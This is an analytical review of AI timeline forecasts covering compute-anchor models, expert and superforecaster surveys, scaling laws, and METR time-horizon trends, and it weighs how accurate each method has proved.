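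The error had such a large effect because it compounds. Effective compute (calculations multiplied by gains in efficiency) grew 10.7-fold a year, not the 3.6-fold that Alexander attributes to Cotra's model. Starting from 10^23 FLOP in 2020, steady growth of 3.6-fold a year reaches the medium-horizon anchor around 2041, while growth of 10.7-fold reaches it around 2031. Cotra's median is later than either date because she expected growth to slow after 2025. Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important. The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion, a gap that takes 23 years to cover at the slower rate and 13 at the faster one.

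The evolution anchor attracted much of the mockery, partly because it treats the average ancestor as a nematode worm. But Alexander found that the forecast hardly changes when only the anchor for a human brain with a horizon of hours to days is kept, because the extremes roughly cancel out. Only the lifetime anchor has been tested in recent years. Growing 10.7-fold a year, effective compute passed 10^28 around 2025, but no change comparable to the Industrial Revolution followed.

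In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Two years later John Crox put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into Davidson's version and got 2030. Correcting the inputs therefore moved the date further than adding self-improvement did. This is encouraging for the method, but it also shows the risk of relying on a single run. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had warned that the model was overconfident because Cotra entered variables such as algorithmic efficiency as single values instead of ranges. Cotra's model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the current median.

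Yudkowsky thought the whole approach was wrong, because he distrusted the anchors and expected some new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. He also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers had thirty years to find better ones, so the true date was probably earlier. No such paradigm had appeared by early 2026, when Alexander was writing, but Yudkowsky was right that the forecast date was too late. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had defended the report in similar terms in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, published on Cold Takes. On this reading, the calculation shows roughly when brute force would be enough, and cleverer methods could arrive sooner.

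Alexander considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible, but he is comparing it with other forecasts, and the event hasn't happened yet. An impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution would mean the world economy growing perhaps ten times faster than its present 2 to 3 per cent a year. Someone can accept every correction to the growth rates and still think that factories, regulators and customers will delay such an impact until the 2040s or later. Cotra's model has no term for regulation, and she suspected that it therefore made early dates look too likely.

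### Turchin's five lines of evidence

Alexey Turchin, a researcher on catastrophic risks, reaches the 2020s by asking about the earliest plausible date instead of the median. Someone responsible for a bridge needs to know when it might first collapse, he argues, and the average date of collapse comes too late to be useful. By dangerous AI he means a system that could beat people in most real-world conflicts, help them build weapons of mass destruction, or run a state's surveillance and weapons. He gives it a 10 per cent chance of arriving before 2030 and offers five lines of evidence:

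1. Computers have reached the lower estimates of the brain's speed. The Summit supercomputer performed 2 × 10^17 operations a second in 2018, against a cautious estimate of 10^16 for the brain.
2. Neural networks are growing towards the size of the brain. If language models kept growing tenfold a year, they would have 100 trillion parameters by 2024, about as many as the brain has synapses on a low estimate.
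3. Surveys of AI experts put the chance of human-level AI before 2030 at roughly 10 per cent or a little more.
4. Hyperbolic curves fitted to human history reach infinity around 2030.
5. The number of people asking when AI will arrive doubles every five to ten years, so a randomly chosen asker probably lives near the end of AI research.

The strength of this agreement as evidence depends on how independent the five lines are. Suppose someone starts with a 10 per cent probability, and each independent piece of evidence doubles the odds. Five independent pieces would raise the probability to 78 per cent, but if the five lines overlap so much that they amount to only two, it would rise to just 31 per cent. Turchin calls his sources "partly independent" and concedes that observed trends in technology influence the polls.

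The polls are not the only evidence that overlaps. Networks grew because chips became cheaper and budgets larger, so the first two lines mostly measure the same boom. The fourth line adds very little. Von Foerster's curve had failed decades earlier, and Vinge's window belongs with the first line because it is a hardware forecast, not a hyperbola. Panov's milestones originally gave 2004, and the curve gives 2024 only because Turchin updated it with more recent events.

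The fifth line of argument would give an early date in almost any year someone used it. If interest doubles every five to ten years until AI arrives, about half of the people who ever ask the question live in the last doubling period. Anyone who reasons this way will conclude that AI is probably about a decade away, and in 1985 they would have predicted the 1990s. Turchin calls this line speculative. When he assumed constant interest, the same kind of argument gave a median of 2085.

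He also had some choice of trend within each line. Image-recognition networks were growing much more slowly than language models and would not have reached 100 trillion parameters until the mid-2030s. Picking the earlier date is reasonable for someone looking for the first 10 per cent of the risk, but the dates then agree partly because he selected them for being early.

Only the growth of computing remains, and it is good evidence even without the other four. Turchin's conclusion has held up better than his argument for it. In Crox's corrected run of Davidson's model, the central estimate for human-level AI is 2030. Turchin gave only a 10 per cent chance of dangerous AI by that year.

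### A wave that fades by 2040

Jin and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion by fitting S-curves to the history of AI itself. They counted the notable AI systems that researchers had built by each year from 1950 to 2023, and modelled the total as a sum of logistic waves:

N(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Here a₀ is a starting value, aᵢ is the number of systems that wave i eventually adds, mᵢ is its midpoint, the year in which it grows fastest, and wᵢ sets how long it lasts. The best fit has three waves, which add about 15, 63 and 1,665 systems and have midpoints in 1957, 1993 and 2024. The third is deep learning, the method behind today's language models. Jin and colleagues treat a wave as over two standard deviations after its midpoint. For the third wave that is 2040, when about 97 per cent of its systems would exist. A count of AI papers gave a similar midpoint and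 an end around 2036. Jin and colleagues conclude that the current wave will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a theoretical breakthrough, and that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

The midpoint of the third wave falls after the last year of data, so the ceiling depends on assuming that the second half of the curve will mirror the first. The decline in Yakovenko's population forecast depends on the same assumption.

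Jin and colleagues also tried a log-periodic power law, the oscillating curve that Johansen and Sornette fitted to world population. On a standard score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, the logistic waves got 168.6 and the power law 168.9. The two are practically tied, so the data do little to settle whether growth will level off or head for a singularity. The logistic waves fitted the systems built in universities much better than the power law did, but companies now lead the field.

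A count of systems is also a poor measure of ability, because a system that can do a week's work counts the same as one that can do a minute's. The number of notable systems could fall while AI improved faster than ever if, for example, training became so expensive that only a few companies could afford it. The model also sets no upper limit on AI as a whole, because it allows for new waves, and each of the last two was far larger than the one before.

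The supply of computing may still slow AI progress. The computation used to train leading models has grown about 3.6-fold a year, while the capacity of newly sold chips has grown only 2.5-fold a year. If both trends continued, the largest training runs' share of the world's AI computing would have to rise by about 44 per cent a year, or tenfold in a little over six years. If training computation instead grew only as fast as the capacity of newly sold chips from the start of 2026, while algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year rather than 10.7-fold. It would then reach Cotra's medium-horizon anchor around 2032 rather than 2031.

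## Asking AI researchers and practised forecasters

Forecasts based on computing power leave out much of what researchers know about their own field, such as which problems they expect to solve soon. Surveys collect that knowledge. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 67 computer scientists when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Others have asked similar questions so often since then that the surveys together form a continuing forecast, and the dates for some of its predictions have now passed.

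### Five surveys and a panel

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report polls they ran in 2012 and 2013. Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied. About two thirds of them had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. The rest were members of the Greek AI association or among the 100 most cited authors in the field. The most cited authors gave a median date of 2050, ten years later than the whole group's.

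Later surveys went to researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The research project AI Impacts ran such surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the last two. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of a similar population. The 2023 survey was still the newest large one in early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026).

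The newest dates come from a smaller panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, set it up in 2025. LEAP regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting political and economic events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers from April and May 2026.

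| Survey | Respondents | Event | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Machines do most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 | Machines do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 | As in 2016 | 2060 |
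| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | As in 2016 | 2047 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Expert panel | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost | 2050 |

The AI Impacts date moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months that included the launch of ChatGPT. But when Zhang and colleagues resurveyed 49 people who had answered in 2016, their pooled date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, although the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

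The 2026 date is later than the 2023 one even though it leaves out physical work, which should make the milestone easier to reach. This is partly, perhaps, because LEAP's experts include many economists and policy researchers. The 2026 date also assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, which the median expert thinks is 80 per cent likely. On that assumption, the expert gives a 25 per cent chance by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Someone with exactly these views would reach an overall probability of 50 per cent only around 2057. Superforecasters gave 2047 on the same assumption.

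Volunteers on the prediction platform Metaculus expect human-level AI much sooner than the LEAP panel does. According to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, as of February 2026 they gave it a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50 per cent chance by 2033. In 2020 their median forecast was fifty years away, but over the year to February 2026 both dates moved two years later. Metaculus's definition includes robotic skills, which makes it harder to meet than LEAP's in one respect, so it does not explain the earlier dates. Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI, and they may be better informed than the panel, more excited, or both.

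### All tasks and all occupations

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 researchers when unaided machines would be able to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and asked 774 researchers the same question about every occupation. The forecast was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, even though occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job. The gap had been wider in 2022, when the forecasts were 2060 and 2164.

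Slow adoption should not explain the gap, because both questions told people to think about feasibility and to ignore work, such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself. However, before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a hard case first probably makes people give a later date. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but few researchers can have expected disruptions large enough to delay automation by 69 years. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause. The answers about single occupations are inconsistent in a similar way, since the pooled date for automating the work of an AI researcher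 fell after the date for all human tasks.

Changing only the question's format moves the forecast date by 17 years. Half the respondents, chosen at random, named the year in which the probability would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The other half gave the probability for dates 10, 20 and 40 years away. The two halves should have agreed, but the first gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level performance at all tasks by 2040, and the second by 2057. This gap is larger than the thirteen-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That shift was still real, because both surveys mixed the formats in the same way.

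Careful readers can also mistake a forecast of experts' opinions for the probability of an event. In 2025, LEAP asked its panel what share of panellists would say in 2030 that a scenario of rapid AI progress was the closest match to reality. The average expert answered 23 per cent, and the institute first reported this as the probability of the scenario. An expert could be certain that 23 per cent of the panel would choose the rapid scenario and still think it had almost no chance of happening. The institute corrected the wording after critics pointed this out, as comments on *Introducing LEAP* record.

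Such large effects suggest that many respondents have no date in mind and work one out when asked. Only 7.6 per cent of respondents to the 2023 survey said they had thought a great deal about when human-level AI would arrive. The respondents are experts in building AI, but few have practised forecasting it.

### Turning answers into one distribution

In the surveys of AI researchers, each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for waiting times, to each person's three points. They then average the curves:

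F(t) = (1/n) × Σ G(t; aᵢ, bᵢ)

Here F(t) is the pooled probability that the event has happened by year t, n is the number of people, and G is the gamma curve for person i, with shape aᵢ and scale bᵢ. The published date is the year in which F reaches 50 per cent. Zhang and colleagues instead draw a single curve from the median shape and the median scale.

The methods treat disagreement differently. Suppose three people each think the yearly chance is constant, but expect a 50 per cent chance that it will have happened after 5, 20 and 50 years respectively. Averaging their curves gives a 10 per cent chance after about 2 years, 50 per cent after 16 and 90 per cent after 96. The median method reaches the same levels after 3, 20 and 66 years. Averaging therefore makes both very early and very late dates more likely. In the 2019 data, the two methods gave nearly the same 50 per cent date, but averaging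 again produced the flatter curve.

For this reason, the early end of a pooled forecast can be ambiguous. The 2023 survey gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level performance at all tasks by 2027. This could mean that every researcher thought it 10 per cent likely, or that a tenth of them were certain of it and the rest gave it no chance. The gamma curve also has to reach 100 per cent eventually, so it cannot represent the view that the event will never happen. Grace and colleagues entered "never" in the 2023 data as 100 million years.

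Müller and Bostrom took the median of the years people named, without fitting a curve. For even odds, the median was 2040. Using the mean would have moved this headline date to 2081, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers pull a mean up.

### Forecasts that have come due

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 superforecasters and experts on catastrophic risks. When its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* came out, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. One was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by 2025, and experts on AI 8.6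 per cent. These forecasts have Brier penalties of 0.95 and 0.84, far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 per cent.

Three other questions concerned benchmark scores in competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four AI questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the AI experts gave them 24.6 per cent. Much the same advance in language models lay behind all four outcomes, so the forecasting failures were not independent.

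According to 80,000 Hours, researchers in 2022 also expected AI to be able to write short Python programs, such as one that sorts a list, around 2027, but it could do so by 2023 or 2024. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, doubts that AI will improve itself explosively, but he accepts that forecasters have "repeatedly underestimated AI progress", citing the institute's later accuracy update.

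The largest error so far is about mathematics research. The 2023 survey asked when AI could solve one of a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input. The pooled answer gave AI even odds of doing so by shortly after 2047, about twenty years later than the forecast for writing a bestselling novel. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the six Millennium problems still open. The survey set a stricter condition by ruling out further human input, but a date after 2047 now looks about two decades too late.

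LEAP's panel had much more evidence when it considered the same subject in August and September 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. Panellists with high forecasts often cited the Olympiad result. Those with low forecasts replied that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while Millennium problems need new concepts, and that people had solved only one of the seven in 25 years.

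If an event that forecasters thought 10 per cent likely happens, that is weak evidence against them, because such events should happen one time in ten. Some panellists also gave low numbers because they took the question to be about winning the prize, and the prize rules require at least two years between publication and the award. Those panellists would have considered a 2027 award almost impossible, so the Riemann proof does not show that they misjudged AI.

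AI progress nearly overtook a more recent forecast while the panel was still answering. In April 2026 the best AI system could complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours, according to METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's model Mythos.

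### Errors in the other direction

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the total was only 0.01 million. So the forecasters who underestimated AI did not underestimate technology in general. Hydrogen plants also take far longer to build than language models take to improve.

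Results within AI are also mixed. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found no bias in Metaculus forecasts when all the questions were pooled. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though that error could be due to chance.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts that 421 people made around the start of 2025 for the end of that year. Most of the forecasters were early in their careers, and half of the 421 expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

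| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics problems (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Security contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Everyday computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

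These forecasters were nearly right about mathematics, too high on software and too low on security. Their worst error was underestimating revenue, even though a common view is that enthusiasts overestimate how fast people will adopt AI. Part of this error came from the survey, which gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the companies were already earning about $6.4 billion a year. But even if the correct figure had tripled, which was at the top of the growth many of them assumed, it would have reached only $19 billion. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

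The clearest examples of forecasts that predicted AI progress too fast are old or come from people with a commercial interest in AI. A minority in Michie's 1972 poll expected computers to reach adult human intelligence within twenty years. 80,000 Hours thinks the leaders of AI companies have been more accurate about recent progress than any other group, but notes that they have also been too optimistic.

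For physical work, the evidence comes mostly from revised forecasts rather than missed dates. Researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than those surveyed in 2016 for automating truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants. Forecasts for 15 of the 18 narrower tasks that the 2016 survey covered had also moved later by 2023. These revisions suggest that researchers came to see the earlier dates as too soon, but the revisions could themselves be wrong. Most of LEAP's forecasts on adoption, such as AI using 7 per cent of American electricity by 2030, can't be scored yet.

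### Bias or wider uncertainty

Shortening every forecast by the same factor does not reliably correct researchers' bias. In 2023 researchers thought AI would need about 24 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, but it needed about three, so their forecast was eight times too long. In the same survey, they also gave 24 years until machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Dividing that by eight gives 2026, but machines cannot yet do this.

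Errors in these forecasts depend on the kind of task. Researchers can check a proof or a program automatically, so they can train AI on huge numbers of attempts and measure the results at once. Physical work and most jobs don't provide such quick, automatic feedback. It is therefore reasonable to expect AI to do tasks with checkable answers sooner than surveys of researchers suggest, especially since LEAP's experts underestimated progress again after the Olympiad result. There is much less reason to expect surveys to be too slow about whole occupations or the economy.

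Even for tasks whose outcomes can be checked, the record is too short to establish how much to correct the forecasts. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament did no better overall than a rule that extended the current trend, and the median of the whole group did not clearly beat it either. Good short-range forecasters also held no distinctive views about long-range risks, so selecting the most accurate forecasters would not settle which later dates to expect.

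The record mainly supports wider uncertainty about the date of human-level AI. The wording of a question can move the median by seventeen years or more, and researchers have missed a major milestone by about two decades. A forecaster who starts from 2047 should therefore give more probability than the survey does to both the next few years and the end of the century. Shifting the whole distribution earlier would raise the probability of an early date but lower that of a late one, and the evidence from jobs and physical tasks needed to justify that shift is lacking.

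Forecasting a sharp singularity also requires a forecast of how fast progress will be after human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching human level. The median answer was 10 per cent, as it was when AI Impacts asked a similar question in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Yet in the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median researcher also gave about even odds to the argument that technical progress would become more than ten times faster within five years if AI did nearly all research. Many researchers apparently expect a large acceleration, but think machines will take more than two years to greatly surpass people.

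Experts in a study by METR (2025) were similarly cautious about a smaller acceleration. They gave a 20.5 per cent chance that AI progress would triple in speed, even if AI had already beaten human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. Superforecasters gave 18 per cent.

Researchers in the 2023 survey gave human-level AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2027. Multiplying this by the 10 per cent chance that AI far surpasses people within the following two years gives a 1 per cent chance that it does so before 2030. Even if the surveys' bias about dates meant that the first figure should have been 30 per cent, the result would be only 3 per cent. The true product could be higher, because researchers who expect human-level AI early may also expect it to improve faster. But the result depends heavily on the second 10 per cent, and no forecast that has come due tests that figure.

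## Extrapolating measured trends since 2020

Forecasters can measure how fast AI is improving and extrapolate the trend, instead of asking people when it will reach some level. Since 2020 this has worked very well for the training loss of language models and fairly well for the length of tasks that AI can complete, although AI is now nearing the upper limit of what the task-length measure can capture.

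### What scaling laws predict

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls as a power of training compute, C:

L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.05

C₀ is a constant to estimate from the data. Multiplying the compute by ten lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, whatever the starting point. Two years later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind separated the size of the model from the amount of text:

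L(N, D) = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited N and D, because nobody can predict every word of a text. Kaplan's team had advised using most of any extra compute to train larger models. Hoffmann's team found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, and their model of 70 billion parameters beat one four times as large that had used the same compute. The earlier power law had fitted well but led to a poor division of extra compute between model size and training text.

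OpenAI tested the method on GPT-4 by predicting the model's final loss shortly after training began. It fitted L(C) = aC^b + c to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the prediction was highly accurate.

However, nobody can tell from a predicted loss which abilities a model will have. If the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9, the typical probability the model gives the right token rises from 13.5 to 15.0 per cent. That is an average over all kinds of text, and a new skill in arithmetic would affect very few of the tokens. Small gains can also have sudden effects. If a task takes 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes about 0.5 per cent of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes about 60 per cent. OpenAI forecast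 GPT-4's pass rate on most of a set of short programming problems, but warned that other abilities remained hard to predict. Companies have since added long periods of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for its successes, and the scaling laws for loss don't cover this stage.

### From task length to time horizon

METR measures abilities directly and expresses them in hours of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure, which has four steps:

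1. METR pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do software, machine-learning and security tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI system attempts each task six times with the same instructions, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results: P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). Here P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
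4. The remaining constant, h, is the 50 per cent time horizon, because P is one half when t equals h.

The horizon therefore measures task difficulty. An AI system with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. It also does not have a 50% chance of success on every such task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

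Horizons are much shorter when the user needs higher reliability. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours but an 80 per cent horizon of about one hour. On the same curve, its 90 per cent horizon would be about 14 minutes.

### Seven months, four months or three

In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228. On the expanded test, the doubling time depended heavily on where the trend line started.

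| Start of trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The recent trend became steeper because the new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for new ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, from 138 minutes to 214. A revision this large can overturn a judgement about the pace of progress. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had concluded from the old figures that progress in 2025 was somewhat, but not much, faster than the historical rate.

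Part of the acceleration may come from using human time as the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI than shorter ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models' horizons passed through this easier range in 2023 and 2024, which makes trends that start in those years look steeper. This effect can't explain the growth since March 2025, when the best horizon was already about an hour.

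Starting from one hour that month, a seven-month doubling time gives about 3.3 hours a year later, and a four-month doubling time gives 8 hours. METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 was at least 16 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The slower forecast was too low by a factor of nearly five, and the faster one fell just below the interval.

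Going from one hour to 16 takes four doublings, so each took about three months, in line with the 89-day trend. Some agreement is expected, because METR calculated that trend in January 2026 from models that covered most of the same year. A fairer test starts from Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which has a horizon of about 4.9 hours according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Four months later, the seven-month doubling time would give about 7 hours and the 89-day one about 13. Only the 13-hour figure is within the interval for Mythos.

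In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the best horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20 per cent chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20 per cent chance that it would exceed about 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that by March this already seemed much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that by November OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, this result is at the upper edge of Cotra's range, though the comparison is rough because the task set had changed again by then.

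The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending and could no longer grow faster than the total. The November figure shows no clear slowdown yet.

### Errors that move the level and errors that move the slope

The human completion times behind these horizons are uncertain. METR (2026) estimated in March that random errors in those times might inflate the best models' 50 per cent horizons enough to require a cut of about 30 per cent, but it could not rule out anything from no cut to 60 per cent. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) instead raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent by counting attempts by people who tried a task and failed, which METR's averages leave out.

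If such errors make every human time wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor too, but the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10 per cent. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error moves a forecast date by only a little over four months.

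An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, long tasks would look too short, and growth at the top of the range too slow. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

The shape of the curve is also uncertain. In its original paper, METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejected a logistic curve because there had been no slowdown from which to estimate a ceiling. Some forecasters expect growth to become faster than exponential, since an AI that has learnt to plan and correct itself over several weeks may need few further skills to work for several months. A commenter on Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* objects that people don't develop this way, since a junior programmer who can complete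 a feature in a few weeks can't automatically lead a project that takes years.

### Running out of tasks

To measure the task length at which an AI system fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the system fails. The expanded task set of January 2026 had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them, relying on estimates for the rest. The longest task took about 30 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period up to February, already described the set as nearly saturated, and METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

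When a model solves nearly every task, the 50 per cent point depends on a few of the longest ones, and a few lucky or unlucky runs can change it a lot. Cotra gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. That range covers 3.6 doublings, or about thirteen months of progress at the recent rate, so it is hard to tell from the measurement whether a model is on trend or many months ahead.

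METR extended the range in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present evidence on abilities that matter for automating AI research, which the full title describes as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Timing people on such tasks is expensive. If METR paid three people $100 an hour to each spend a working month on one task, that measurement would cost about $50,000.

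Long tasks are also harder to grade, because they usually involve choices that no program can check. In one of the new tests, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. They did rate newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show improvement, but they don't give a task length in hours that would extend the old curve.

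### How many hours would be enough?

To predict a date for full automation, forecasters would need to know what horizon it requires, even if their curve were perfect. The table starts from a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and shows when that horizon would reach three possible thresholds.

| Threshold | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | mid-2027 | early 2028 |
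| One working year (2,000 hours) | mid-2028 | early 2030 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | early 2029 | early 2031 |

Requiring 80 per cent reliability would push these dates back further. Mythos's 50 per cent horizon was about five times its 80 per cent horizon, and closing a fivefold gap takes another eight months on the fast trend or sixteen on the slow one.

Nobody has a good way to choose between the thresholds. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo had assumed this would require an 80 per cent horizon of three years, but lowered the requirement to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him. At the four-month doubling time he uses, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

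METR says an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do a day of anyone's job. Its human testers work without background knowledge, like freelancers on their first day, and an experienced employee would often finish the same work sooner. Its main tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score.

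AI time horizons may be much shorter in daily work than on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have published on work inside the companies. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work and 177 times Google's, which would make the companies' figures about 12 and 9 minutes.

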